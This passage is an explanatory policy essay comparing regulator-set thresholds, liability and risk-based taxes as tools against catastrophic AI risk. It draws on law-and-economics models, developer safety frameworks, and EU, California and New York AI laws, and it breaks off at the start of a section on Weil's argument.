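# Mandated thresholds, liability and taxes as instruments against AI risk

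## The gap between private and social thresholds, and three ways to close it

Mandated thresholds, liability and risk-based levies are legal instruments a government can use when a company's activity endangers outsiders. A mandated threshold is a point, set by a regulator, beyond which an activity counts as dangerous and the company must stop or take on extra duties. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm after it occurs. A risk-based levy is a tax or fee the company pays before any harm occurs, in proportion to the harm the state expects. Familiar examples of the three are hygiene rules for milk, damages for road accidents and taxes on carbon emissions. The instruments matter for artificial intelligence because developers now say their most capable systems could, without safeguards, help people make weapons or break into well-defended computers, and a developer would bear only part of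 the resulting loss.

### External harm

The part that the developer does not bear is called external harm, or an externality. It falls on people other than the party whose decision causes it, and that party does not pay for it. Hsu's *Prices versus quantities* defines an externality slightly more broadly, as an effect on someone else that the decision-maker does not consider. For example, a factory owner who counts wages and fuel but not the harm that smoke does to the neighbours will run the factory too hard. In 1920 the economist A. C. Pigou set out a remedy, now called a Pigouvian tax. The tax on each unit of an activity equals the harm that one more unit does, so the owner weighs the same costs as society.

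An AI developer often has to decide whether to release a system or hold it back. When some of the harm would fall on others, the developer sets its cutoff for release in the wrong place, because it treats as dangerous only the systems that are dangerous to itself.

Suppose releasing a system brings a gain of $1 billion and has a probability *p* of causing $100 billion of harm. Assume for the moment that the gain is the same for the developer and for society. Society's expected loss is *p* × $100 billion, so it should refuse release once *p* passes 1%. If the developer bears a tenth of the harm, its expected loss is only *p* × $10 billion, so it refuses only once *p* passes 10%.

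Even a developer who calculates carefully and estimates the odds correctly will release systems that should not be released, namely those whose probability of harm falls between the two thresholds. At a probability of 5%, the expected harm is $5 billion, of which the developer bears $0.5 billion. The developer then expects a net gain of $0.5 billion, while society as a whole expects a net loss of $4 billion.

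The gap depends on the assumption that society and the developer gain equally from the release. If the release were worth $10 billion to society and $1 billion to the developer, society's cutoff would also be 10% and the gap would vanish. In general, the developer is too lenient when its share of the harm is smaller than its share of the gain. The gap narrows when customers benefit by more than they pay, as they usually do with useful products, and widens when the developer merely takes profit from its rivals. The argument for intervening therefore holds only if a larger share of the harm than of the benefit falls on others. That seems likely for a disaster that does more damage than the company is worth, but much less certain for everyday faults.

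### Three ways back to 1%

A regulator can simply forbid release above 1%. The developer's own cutoff of 10% then no longer matters.

The law can instead make the developer pay the remaining 90% of the loss if harm occurs. A developer that would already lose $10 billion then owes another $90 billion. Its expected loss becomes *p* × $100 billion, so it voluntarily refuses any risk above 1%.

Alternatively, the state can charge the developer a levy before release, equal to 90% of the expected harm. At a 5% risk, the levy is $4.5 billion. Together with the developer's own expected loss of $0.5 billion, this far exceeds the gain, so the developer holds the system back. At a 0.5% risk, the levy is $450 million and the developer's own expected loss is $50 million. The developer still comes out $500 million ahead, so it releases the system, as society would want.

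In theory the three are equivalent, but their results differ when officials misjudge the risk or a developer can't be made to pay in full. If officials believe that every system is half as risky as it really is, the ban allows systems with a true risk of up to 2%, and the levy allows those with a risk of up to about 1.8%. Liability depends on the developer's wealth rather than the officials' estimate. A company worth $40 billion cannot lose more than that, whatever a court orders, so its cutoff rises to 2.5%. If it also has an even chance of avoiding a lawsuit, it loses $10 billion for certain and another $30 billion half the time, and the cutoff rises to 4%.

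Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has fewer assets than the harm it may cause, because it can never be made to pay for all of that harm. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, treats limited assets and the chance of escaping suit as the two things that dilute a party's incentive to be careful. Diluted liability is liability that deters too little for either reason. Courts can offset the chance of escape with punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss. If half of all injurers escape suit, doubling the award restores the expected payment, but it adds no deterrence for a company that could not pay the original sum.

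Besides deciding whether to release, the developer can usually take care, which means spending or restraint that lowers the chance or size of harm, such as more testing, tighter access or a slower rollout. Shavell defines the first-best level of care as the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm. A fully informed planner would choose this level, and it is the standard for judging every instrument.

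*Liability for accidents* (Shavell, 2008) compares the two main forms of liability. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm it causes, whether or not it was careless. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires. Negligence is the usual rule, and courts reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities, such as the use of explosives. Either rule could hold the developer to 1%. A court applying strict liability needs to observe only the harm, while a court applying negligence must also determine how much care was right and how much the developer took. In the example, it would have to decide after the fact that a release at 5% was careless.

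### Where developers draw the line themselves

Developers already class their own systems by danger. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI reported in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. By 1 September, it had classed Astra as Critical in cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rulebook for severe risks.

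A model qualifies for the Critical label if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened real-world critical systems and build working attacks on them, at every level of severity, without human intervention. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target given only a broad goal. OpenAI based its finding on benchmarks and expert trials. In one trial, Astra chained previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser, escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

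OpenAI released Astra despite the label. It delayed parts of Astra's development and launch, strengthened its monitoring, and at first limited the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. It then judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed the company's warning that these measures may slow or stop legitimate work, some of it unrelated to cybersecurity.

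Anthropic uses two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, which its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes. A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, while a CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts whose scarcity holds back the development of new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later on 22 September, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities. It found that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 with the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to the Fable models.

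Anthropic held its judgment on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty" and ran most of that model's evaluations in-house. There is some outside scrutiny of its models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, tested Opus 5.5 before release, and MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination* examines the public evidence behind the finding on Mythos 5.1. But Anthropic uses outside testers' results as an input and makes the launch decision itself.

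The company can also change the criterion. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy that contains these levels as a "voluntary framework", and its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, CB-2 used to cover models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but the new wording looks harder for a model to meet.

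This doesn't prove that either company's cutoff is too lenient. Both made real sacrifices, and OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks after an earlier security incident. The levels also describe what a model can do, not how likely it is to cause a loss of a given size, so nobody can read them as a 1% or 10% threshold. The worry is that the company that profits from a release also writes the criterion, runs most of the tests and decides when the safeguards are good enough. The example shows that its interests favor a more lenient cutoff than is best for society.

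### Price or quantity, before or after

A government that wants to move the private threshold closer to the social one must choose whether to set a price or a quantity, and whether to intervene before or after harm occurs.

| Instrument | What the state fixes | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Designation threshold | Quantity: what may go ahead, and on what terms | Before harm |
| Risk-based levy | Price: a charge on expected harm | Before harm |
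| Liability | Price: the bill for actual harm | After harm |

*Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) sorts AI laws by whether they act before or after harm occurs. It classes licensing and pre-release testing as preventive, and incident reporting and duties to take down content as responsive. It places liability partly in each group, because courts award money after the event but the prospect of paying changes what a company does beforehand. "After" in the table therefore refers to when the company has to pay.

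A designation threshold hardly counts as a "quantity instrument" in Hsu's usage. Such a threshold is a criterion, such as training compute (the amount of calculation that goes into training a system) or a test result, above which the law classes a system as dangerous and applies extra duties or limits. Hsu reserves "quantity instrument" for schemes in which the state caps total pollution and lets companies trade permits under the cap, and treats older, source-by-source regulation as separate from both permits and taxes. A designation threshold caps neither the number of systems nor the total risk, so a hundred systems could each pass at 0.9% risk. Developers also cannot trade the right to cross it, so it lacks what Hsu regards as a main virtue of both permits and taxes, that they steer reductions to whoever can make them most cheaply.

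A designation threshold is a quantity instrument in a looser sense. It is a pass-fail trigger with which the state decides which activity may go ahead, or which safeguards it requires, without setting the cost of complying. With a levy, the state sets the cost and the developer decides how much risk to run. The two instruments create different incentives for systems just under the threshold. Suppose a system has a 0.9% chance of causing harm, and a $300 million safeguard would cut that chance to 0.1%. The safeguard would spare society $800 million of expected harm, but would save the developer, which bears a tenth of the harm, only $80 million. The system already passes under the 1% ban, so the developer does not buy the safeguard, though it would under an accurate levy or full liability.

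### Why liability is not a tax that arrives late

Taxes and liability both work as prices, but Shavell explains in a note to his 1983 paper why they differ. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman compared a limit on pollution with a tax on it and stressed that neither has a natural advantage. The authority may set the limit wrongly because it does not know the costs and benefits of preventing pollution, and it may set the tax wrongly because it does not know in advance how much damage the pollution will do. Shavell instead compared regulation with liability, under which a court sets the sum only after harm has happened, when, he presumes, little doubt remains about its size. Liability therefore avoids the tax's problem of unknown damage, but it has a different weakness, which is that the incentive to prevent harm is diluted.

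In the example, an official who sets the levy needs to know both the probability of harm and its size, while a court needs only the size, which it can observe after the harm occurs. But the levy on a 5% risk is $4.5 billion, and damages after a disaster are $90 billion. Many companies could pay the first but not the second. Shavell notes in his 2008 article that taxes on expected harm, unlike liability, do not require the injurer to have substantial assets. Liability has an administrative advantage, since its administrative costs arise only when harm occurs, while officials have to assess a levy on every risky release.

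He assumes that the size of the harm is clear afterwards, which is reasonable for his example of a felled tree that hits a neighbour's garage, but much less so for a loss of $100 billion spread over millions of people.

### The positions and the disputes

Supporters of mandated thresholds argue that some harms are too grave to risk and then repair, so a public body should set the threshold and enforce it before release. Supporters of liability argue that developers know their own systems best and will take proper care if they must pay for any harm that follows. Supporters of taxes argue that a charge on expected harm makes developers take other people's losses into account but lets them choose how to reduce the risk. They add that the charge also influences companies that couldn't afford to pay for a disaster.

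They disagree on four points. The first is how quickly marginal damage (the extra harm from one more unit of the risky activity) grows as the activity expands, which Weitzman built into a formula for choosing between prices and quantities. The second is whether the developer or the regulator knows more about the danger. The third is whether anything measurable, such as compute or a test score, tracks expected harm closely enough to support a threshold or a levy. The fourth is whether, after a disaster, victims could trace the harm to a developer and the developer could pay for it. The answers may favour different instruments, which leaves room for joint use, where two or more instruments apply to the same activity.

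## The case for thresholds set by a regulator

The case for a mandated threshold begins with harms that money cannot repair. A court can make a company pay for a burnt warehouse, but damages cannot bring back people killed in an engineered epidemic or recall a weapon design that strangers have copied. A threshold applies before release, while the developer can still hold the system back or add safeguards. It also applies to every developer whose system crosses it, including those that would never have stopped voluntarily.

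### Regulation first, liability second

Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) defend a careful version of this position in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*. They give tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, a "subsidiary" role. If they had to choose, they would probably choose administrative regulation, in which officials set safety standards or license risky activities. They would still use liability to fill the gap until such rules exist, and to support them afterwards.

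Much of the case for thresholds set by a regulator rests on harms that liability deters poorly because of their size or kind. A judgment-proof company has no financial reason to guard against the part of a loss that it could never pay. Judges also sometimes limit liability for very large losses, because they regard "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability as unfair. Other harms never lead to a claim for damages. If AI systems distort an election, few voters could show a court a physical injury or damaged property, but a regulator could still require precautions.

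Courts can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment on a claim, and most viable claims settle, which creates no precedent. Van der Merwe and colleagues therefore worry that tort doctrine will develop too slowly to guide companies whose technology changes quickly.

They also point to a problem that would remain even if every developer could pay in full. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who has most overestimated the item's value. Suppose five developers face the release decision in the earlier example under full liability, so each should refuse any risk above 1%. Their systems all have a true risk of 2%, but their estimates differ: 0.8%, 1.5%, 2%, 2.5% and 3.2%. The estimates are correct on average, and four of the five developers hold back. The fifth releases its system because it has underestimated the risk the most.

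A regulator replaces the five estimates with its own, so the most optimistic company no longer decides. This removes the bias, but the regulator can still be wrong. If its estimate happens to be 0.8%, all five systems are released.

Negligence law can make developers less willing to look for danger. A company that investigates and documents a risk creates a record that a victim's lawyer may later use against it. Ramakrishnan takes a harder line in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* than he did in the earlier joint article. In a passage reprinted by The ALI Adviser, he calls the effects of tort liability "actively perverse" in some respects, given how heavily society relies on developers to discover these risks. He sees an urgent need for government institutions or neutral experts with the power to investigate and reduce the risks. In the meantime, he expects tort law to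 do most of the governing because existing regulation is "anemic".

Van der Merwe and colleagues accept that regulators will probably know less than the companies they oversee, that regulation may fall behind the technology, and that industry may capture the agency. For these reasons, they would keep liability alongside regulation. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability should have the central role.

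### What happens to a promise when rivals do not stop

The other part of the argument concerns competition. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that one company's irresponsible practices can weaken other companies' incentives to be careful. Two developers might have nearly identical systems, each worth $1 billion to its maker. If only one releases its system, the customers go to that company, so the cautious developer gives up $1 billion but prevents little of the danger.

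Anthropic gave a reason of this kind in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* traces that promise to the first version of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the unconditional commitment. The company now argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying more bluntly that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

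In the new policy, what Anthropic promises to do alone differs from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For models that could help create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier developer make a strong case that its safeguards would stop even well-resourced attackers from misusing or stealing the model. Anthropic itself promises to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more uses, and to send policymakers recommendations on detecting and responding to such threats.

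Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, retains an appendix on commitments related to competitors, which describes when the company would still delay. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it leads and that no competitor will soon develop a comparable model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can. These conditions support the case for regulation, because a rule binding on all frontier developers would give Anthropic the assurance about rivals that it says it lacks. The company also says that third-party oversight of all relevant developers would probably be the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations.

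The episode is limited evidence of competitive pressure. Anthropic is explaining why it relaxed its own rule, so it has an interest in how the decision is seen. It also concedes that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". The blogger thezvi complains in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had already changed requirements somewhat when they became inconvenient, which suggests that rivals were not the only cause. OpenAI's two-week training pause also shows that a company can stop alone for a short time. Still, the episode shows that a company can abandon a voluntary threshold just when keeping it becomes burdensome.

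Like thresholds, liability and taxes would bind a developer's rivals if the law applied them to every developer. Competition is therefore a reason to prefer law to voluntary commitments, but only partly a reason to prefer thresholds to liability or taxes. Thresholds have an extra advantage when a rival has too little money for damages to deter it, or is too optimistic to expect them. Even then, a threshold binds only the rivals within the regulator's jurisdiction, which is why Anthropic asks countries to harmonize their rules.

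### A model in which approval beats a tax

Economists have tried to show formally that a regulator's decision can do better than a price. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) model one developer with one finished system over two periods, the short run and the long run. In the first period, the developer may release the system to everybody or to a limited group. The economists call the limited release beta testing, a term they also use for red-teaming, in which experts look for weaknesses. A larger test is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer uses what it has learned to decide whether to release the system widely or withdraw it.

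Users benefit from the system and consider any harm it may do to them. Everyone, including the developer, suffers the external harm, which grows with the number of users. The developer is the only seller and charges the most that users will pay, so it collects the whole benefit. It is also more optimistic than the rest of society about external harm, and neither side revises its view just because the other disagrees.

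Suppose there are 99 possible users, each of whom gains a net benefit of 10. The external harm falls on 100 people, the users and the developer. Let *h* be the harm that society expects each user to cause to each of these people. One more user brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 100*h*, so release is worthwhile only if *h* is at most 0.1. In general, with *N* users and a net benefit of *b* each, society's cutoff is *b*/(*N* + 1).

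Without any policy, the developer collects the full 10 and counts only the harm to itself. Even if it shares society's estimate, it releases the system whenever *h* is below 10, a cutoff a hundred times too high.

**Charging for realized harm.** Suppose the state applies strict liability and victims always recover in full. If the developer shares society's beliefs, it expects to pay 100*h* per user and makes the right choice in both periods. But if it expects only half the harm that society does, it expects to pay 50*h* per user and releases the system at any *h* up to 0.2.

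At *h* = 0.15, for example, society expects each user to cause 15 of harm for a benefit of 10, a net loss of 5. The developer expects to bear 7.5 and come out 2.5 ahead. Although the eventual bill would be correct, the developer acts on what it expects to pay.

A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's estimate of expected harm, avoids this problem because the developer has to pay it whatever the developer believes. At *h* = 0.15, the tax is 14.85 per user for the harm to the 99 others. Guerreiro and colleagues add a correction of 0.075 because the developer also underestimates the harm to itself. The tax, the correction and the 0.075 of harm the developer does expect to suffer add up to 15, so it refuses to release.

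The harder problem is deciding how many people to include in the test. Suppose society thinks a successful test is equally likely to show almost no harm or an *h* of 0.3, which averages 0.15. Full release would be worth nearly 10 per user after the first result, and the second would lead to withdrawal, so the information is worth 5 per user on average. In the meantime, society loses 5 for each person in the test. Suppose also that the two periods count equally and that the chance of learning anything is the square root of the share of users in the test. The best test then has about 25 people, an even chance of producing an answer, and an expected net value of about 124.

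A developer that expects half as much harm puts the probability of good news at 75%. It values the information at 7.5 per user and, under the same tax, tests about 56 people. The extra information isn't worth the extra harm, so the net value to society falls to about 93.

A first-period tax can correct this too if it includes another term that offsets the developer's optimism about the test. But officials need to know the developer's beliefs to calculate that term, and they can't rely on the developer to report them truthfully, because a developer that pretends to be pessimistic pays less tax.

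The regulator can cap the test at 25 people, then approve or forbid wide release based on the results. Every developer in the model wants a larger test than is best for society, so each tests on the full 25. The regulator needs only its own estimate of the harm. Guerreiro and colleagues show that this policy reaches the first-best outcome, even when a developer cannot pay more than its sales revenue.

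### How much the model proves

Regulation's advantage over taxation is smaller than this suggests. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a simple tax already gets the final release decision right, even when officials know nothing about the developer's beliefs. The regulator sets the tax at zero if it judges the system beneficial, and at the full sale price if it judges the system harmful, which leaves the developer no reason to sell. Regulation does better only at setting the scale of testing. A single first-period tax rate applies to all developers, however optimistic they are, so the most optimistic test with too many people and the least optimistic with too few. In the example with 56 testers, the tax still achieves three quarters of the best possible value.

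They also concede that a discontinuous tax could copy their rule. The developer would owe nothing if it tested exactly the right number of people and would lose its revenue if it tested any other number. Such a tax is effectively a mandate. The model therefore supports official control of the quantity, mainly over taxes that charge every user the same rate.

The result also depends on measuring welfare by society's beliefs. Suppose the developer in the example is right, and the system's true *h* is 0.075 rather than the 0.15 society assigns it. Each user then brings 10 of benefit and 7.5 of harm, so a ban loses 2.5 of net benefit per user. The model cannot show that officials judge danger better than developers, because it uses the officials' estimate as the standard.

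The model has only one developer, so it has no competition either. It therefore neither supports nor contradicts the claim that thresholds protect careful companies from careless ones.

A more awkward problem for supporters of thresholds is that the model assumes the developer can undo a first-period release, after which the system does no further harm. This assumption suits the precedents that Guerreiro and colleagues cite, such as the UK financial regulator's 2015 "sandbox", in which firms try out new products on limited groups of customers. Although a regulator can end the trial of a payment app, it cannot recall an AI model whose files people have already downloaded, and a test that helped someone make a weapon could do permanent damage by itself. The formal argument therefore applies least well to the harms that provide the strongest moral reason for acting in advance. For those harms,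 the regulator would need tests that expose nobody to the danger, such as closed trials by experts.

An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), reached a weaker conclusion. It also let the developer choose how innovative the system should be, with more innovation bringing more uncertainty. Testing followed by approval did not guarantee an efficient result, because the developer might choose the wrong level of innovation before any regulator became involved. The 2025 version leaves out this choice by starting with a finished system. Real developers do make this choice, so much of the risk is already determined before a regulator who acts only at release gets involved.

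Even with these reservations, the model supports the view that an official who can order a limited trial and then decide on wider release does not need to know what the developer privately thinks. The official does need enough skill to choose the trial and interpret its results. Guerreiro and colleagues say that doing this worldwide would take large public investment in computing resources and expertise.

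### What the law designates

Legislatures have mostly designated models by training compute, which officials can check against a number, and attached duties to the designation. This is simpler than approving models case by case. How well compute tracks danger is a separate question. Three of the main laws as of December 2026 are listed below, and New York's is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

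| Law | Criterion | Consequence | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ operations in training, or a Commission decision | Notice to the Commission, evaluation, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, release reports, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
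| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in annual revenue | Published safety framework, incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |

The European law gives officials the most discretion. Article 51 covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", meaning those with high-impact capabilities. A model is presumed to have such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The European Commission can also designate a model below that figure if it considers the model equivalent. Annex XIII lists what the Commission should weigh: the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the data, the compute, the kinds of input and output, test results and the number of users. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high impact on the market.

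Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the criterion, or after it learns that the model will. The provider may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute, and the Commission decides. If the Commission designates a model on its own initiative, the provider can ask for a reassessment after six months.

In Europe, a provider can release a designated model without a license. It must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. Article 93 also allows the Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and the Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Of the three laws, this one comes closest to the release decision in the formal model. But since the provider can release the model first, the Commission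 may have to use this power after people have started using the model.

California's SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk, and must report on each new frontier model when it releases it. It must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. It also breaks the law if it fails to follow its own framework. This makes a voluntary commitment enforceable, but the developer still writes the commitment and can revise it if it publishes its reasons. The law uses a compute threshold to determine which developers need a framework, and lets each of them decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

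The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul and lawmakers then agreed on amendments that dropped that clause and brought the law close to California's. New York still sets a shorter deadline than California for reporting safety incidents, at 72 hours.

The fines differ in what they can deter. In the running example, the developer gains $1 billion from release, so a $1 million fine is a thousandth of the gain. A company that expected nothing worse could treat it as a small cost of doing business. A European fine could reach €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which is serious but still less than the gain. The power to withdraw a model matters more than the fines because withdrawal takes away the gain.

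Neither state law stops a release whose harm nobody could repair, although preventing such releases is the strongest reason for thresholds. The laws can still help with the problem Ramakrishnan identifies, because they make developers investigate and report risks that liability might encourage them to ignore.

### Federal pre-emption and the next Congress

A federal law can displace state thresholds on the same subject, which is called pre-emption. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and the White House followed in March with a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed statement that federal law overrides conflicting state AI laws. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026)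 notes that none of these is a statute.

The leading bill in the House of Representatives is the FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), it covers developers that train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. The original text would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which make up much of what California and New York now require.

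On 19 November, Trahan published an outline that would turn this ceiling into a floor, so that federal law would override only weaker state laws. She has not released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January, which improves her chances, though the president who ordered the challenge to state laws remains in office.

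The administration's opposition has already stopped one state from setting a threshold. Utah's HB 286 used the same figures as California, 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue, and would have required public safety plans and incident reports within 15 days. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a state House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House said it was "categorically opposed". Its sponsor, the Republican Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back.

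On 1 December Fiefia debated federal preemption with Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Fiefia wanted the federal government to handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines and the states to keep matters such as fraud and children's safety. Schruers wanted one standard for companies to follow in all 50 states. For catastrophic risk, the case for thresholds supports a national rule, since a rule that covers more rivals relieves more competitive pressure, but it does not support a national rule that removes state duties without comparable replacements.

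Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law when the panel met. Some groups want it to go beyond reports and audits. Lau and colleagues describe a roadmap published by the Leadership Now Project, an association of business leaders. The roadmap would let the government halt the deployment of models that pose a catastrophic risk.

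## The case for liability after harm

Officials who set a threshold must judge a system before anyone has seen it fail, while under liability the state can wait until harm occurs. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to find out how dangerous its system is and what would make it safer, even if officials know neither. Supporters think this suits AI well, because developers do not yet know how to make very capable systems reliably safe.

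### Why paying for harm leads to the right amount of care

Shavell sets out the argument for strict liability with three quantities: *x*, the amount an injurer spends on care; *p*(*x*), the chance of an accident at that level of spending; and *h*, the harm an accident would do. The first-best level of care makes *x* + *p*(*x*)*h* as small as possible. Under strict liability the injurer pays for both the care and the harm, so it chooses that level.

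Suppose an AI system could cause an accident that does $100 million of harm to outsiders, and its developer can choose among three levels of care.

| Spending on care | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 10% | $10 million | $10 million |
| $2 million | 4% | $4 million | $6 million |
| $5 million | 2% | $2 million | $7 million |

The first $2 million is worth spending because it removes $6 million of expected harm. The next $3 million removes only $2 million more of expected harm, so the developer should stop at $2 million. A developer that pays for all harm bears the costs in the last column, so it spends $2 million. The court only has to see the $100 million loss and order the developer to pay it.

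Under negligence, the court needs the whole table to set the legal standard at $2 million, and it must also find out how much the developer spent. If it gets both right, the developer again spends $2 million, since meeting the standard means it owes no damages. But if the court mistakenly sets the standard at $5 million, the developer spends $5 million, because spending $2 million would leave it liable for another $4 million of expected harm. If the court sets no standard, perhaps because the industry has no established precaution against the danger, the developer spends nothing.

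Strict liability works well only if the court values the harm correctly. If courts award twice the true loss, the developer's cheapest choice under strict liability is to spend $5 million on care, which is too much. Under negligence with the right standard, it still spends $2 million, because a developer that meets the standard owes nothing however large the awards are.

Awards can also be too small. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, notes that American damages for a death leave out the value of the life to the person who died. He would change this rule because developers that don't have to pay for that loss will do too little to prevent deaths.

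### How much of the activity to allow

Under negligence, developers may deploy too many systems even if courts set the right standard of care. In the table, a system with the best level of care costs society $6 million, made up of $2 million for care and $4 million in expected harm. A careful developer pays only for the care under negligence, so it will deploy a system that brings in $3 million, although society loses $3 million on it. Under strict liability, it would have to count the full $6 million and would not deploy the system. Shavell finds that this excess grows with the expected harm that remains after proper care. He extends the point to any decision that courts would find hard to include in the standard of care, such as how much research and development a company does.

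In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil expects courts to examine a developer's testing and safeguards but not its decision to build a powerful, poorly understood system at all. He gives the example of a driver who hits someone with an SUV. The court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a smaller car would have been enough.

Weil wants courts to treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands as an "abnormally dangerous" activity, like blasting or keeping a tiger, which already carry strict liability in American law.

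Ramakrishnan defends negligence against this proposal. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner can break into a stranger's crypto wallet. A general rule of strict liability for misuse would make the developer pay for the theft, a result he considers implausible. Under negligence, a court can consider that the same model also teaches many honest people, and that the developer captures only part of the benefit to them.

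In one version of the earlier release example, the system is worth $10 billion to society but only $1 billion to its developer. Under full strict liability, the developer would not release the system if it had a 5% chance of causing the $100 billion disaster, even though the release would leave society $5 billion better off on average.

Weil replies that governments should reward such benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, rather than let developers impose risks on others as a hidden subsidy. He also expects developers to find many precautions that reduce danger without giving up much of the benefit. His answer works if the money reaches the right projects, but to choose them officials would have to estimate benefits that developers cannot turn into revenue. The state would therefore still have a difficult measurement to make under strict liability, although it would avoid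 another.

Ramakrishnan's own remedy is to make negligence easier to prove. If a model clearly malfunctions, for instance by encouraging a child to commit suicide, he would let a jury find the developer negligent without further evidence of what it did wrong. Victims would have less to prove, but developers still would not have to pay for harm that occurs despite reasonable care.

### The cost of lawsuits

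Liability costs little to administer until harm occurs, but the legal process is then expensive. Shavell reports estimates that its costs, including lawyers and litigants' time, average a dollar or more for every dollar that victims receive.

In the table, a strictly liable developer that takes the best level of care expects to pay $4 million in damages. At a dollar of administrative costs for each dollar of damages, the legal process adds another $4 million on average. A regulator that could review the system reliably for $1 million would be cheaper. Liability's cost advantage is therefore clearest for activities that rarely do harm, and smaller for those that produce a steady flow of claims. The dollar-for-dollar ratio is an average across lawsuits of every kind, so it may be a poor guide to a dispute over a single large AI accident.

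It is unclear which form of liability costs less to administer. Strict liability should produce more claims, because even careful injurers must pay, but each negligence claim costs more because the two sides argue about whether the injurer took enough care.

Insurance compensates victims far more cheaply than courts do, so Shavell concludes that liability is worth its cost only if it makes people more careful. But victims do not always sue when a lawsuit would have that effect. He describes a harm that a company could prevent with certainty for a hundredth of what it costs the victim. If suing would cost more than the loss, the victim will not sue, so the company has no reason to prevent the harm. A company whose AI system costs each of a million people $50 could escape liability for the same reason unless they sued together.

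### Weil's answer to those who would regulate first

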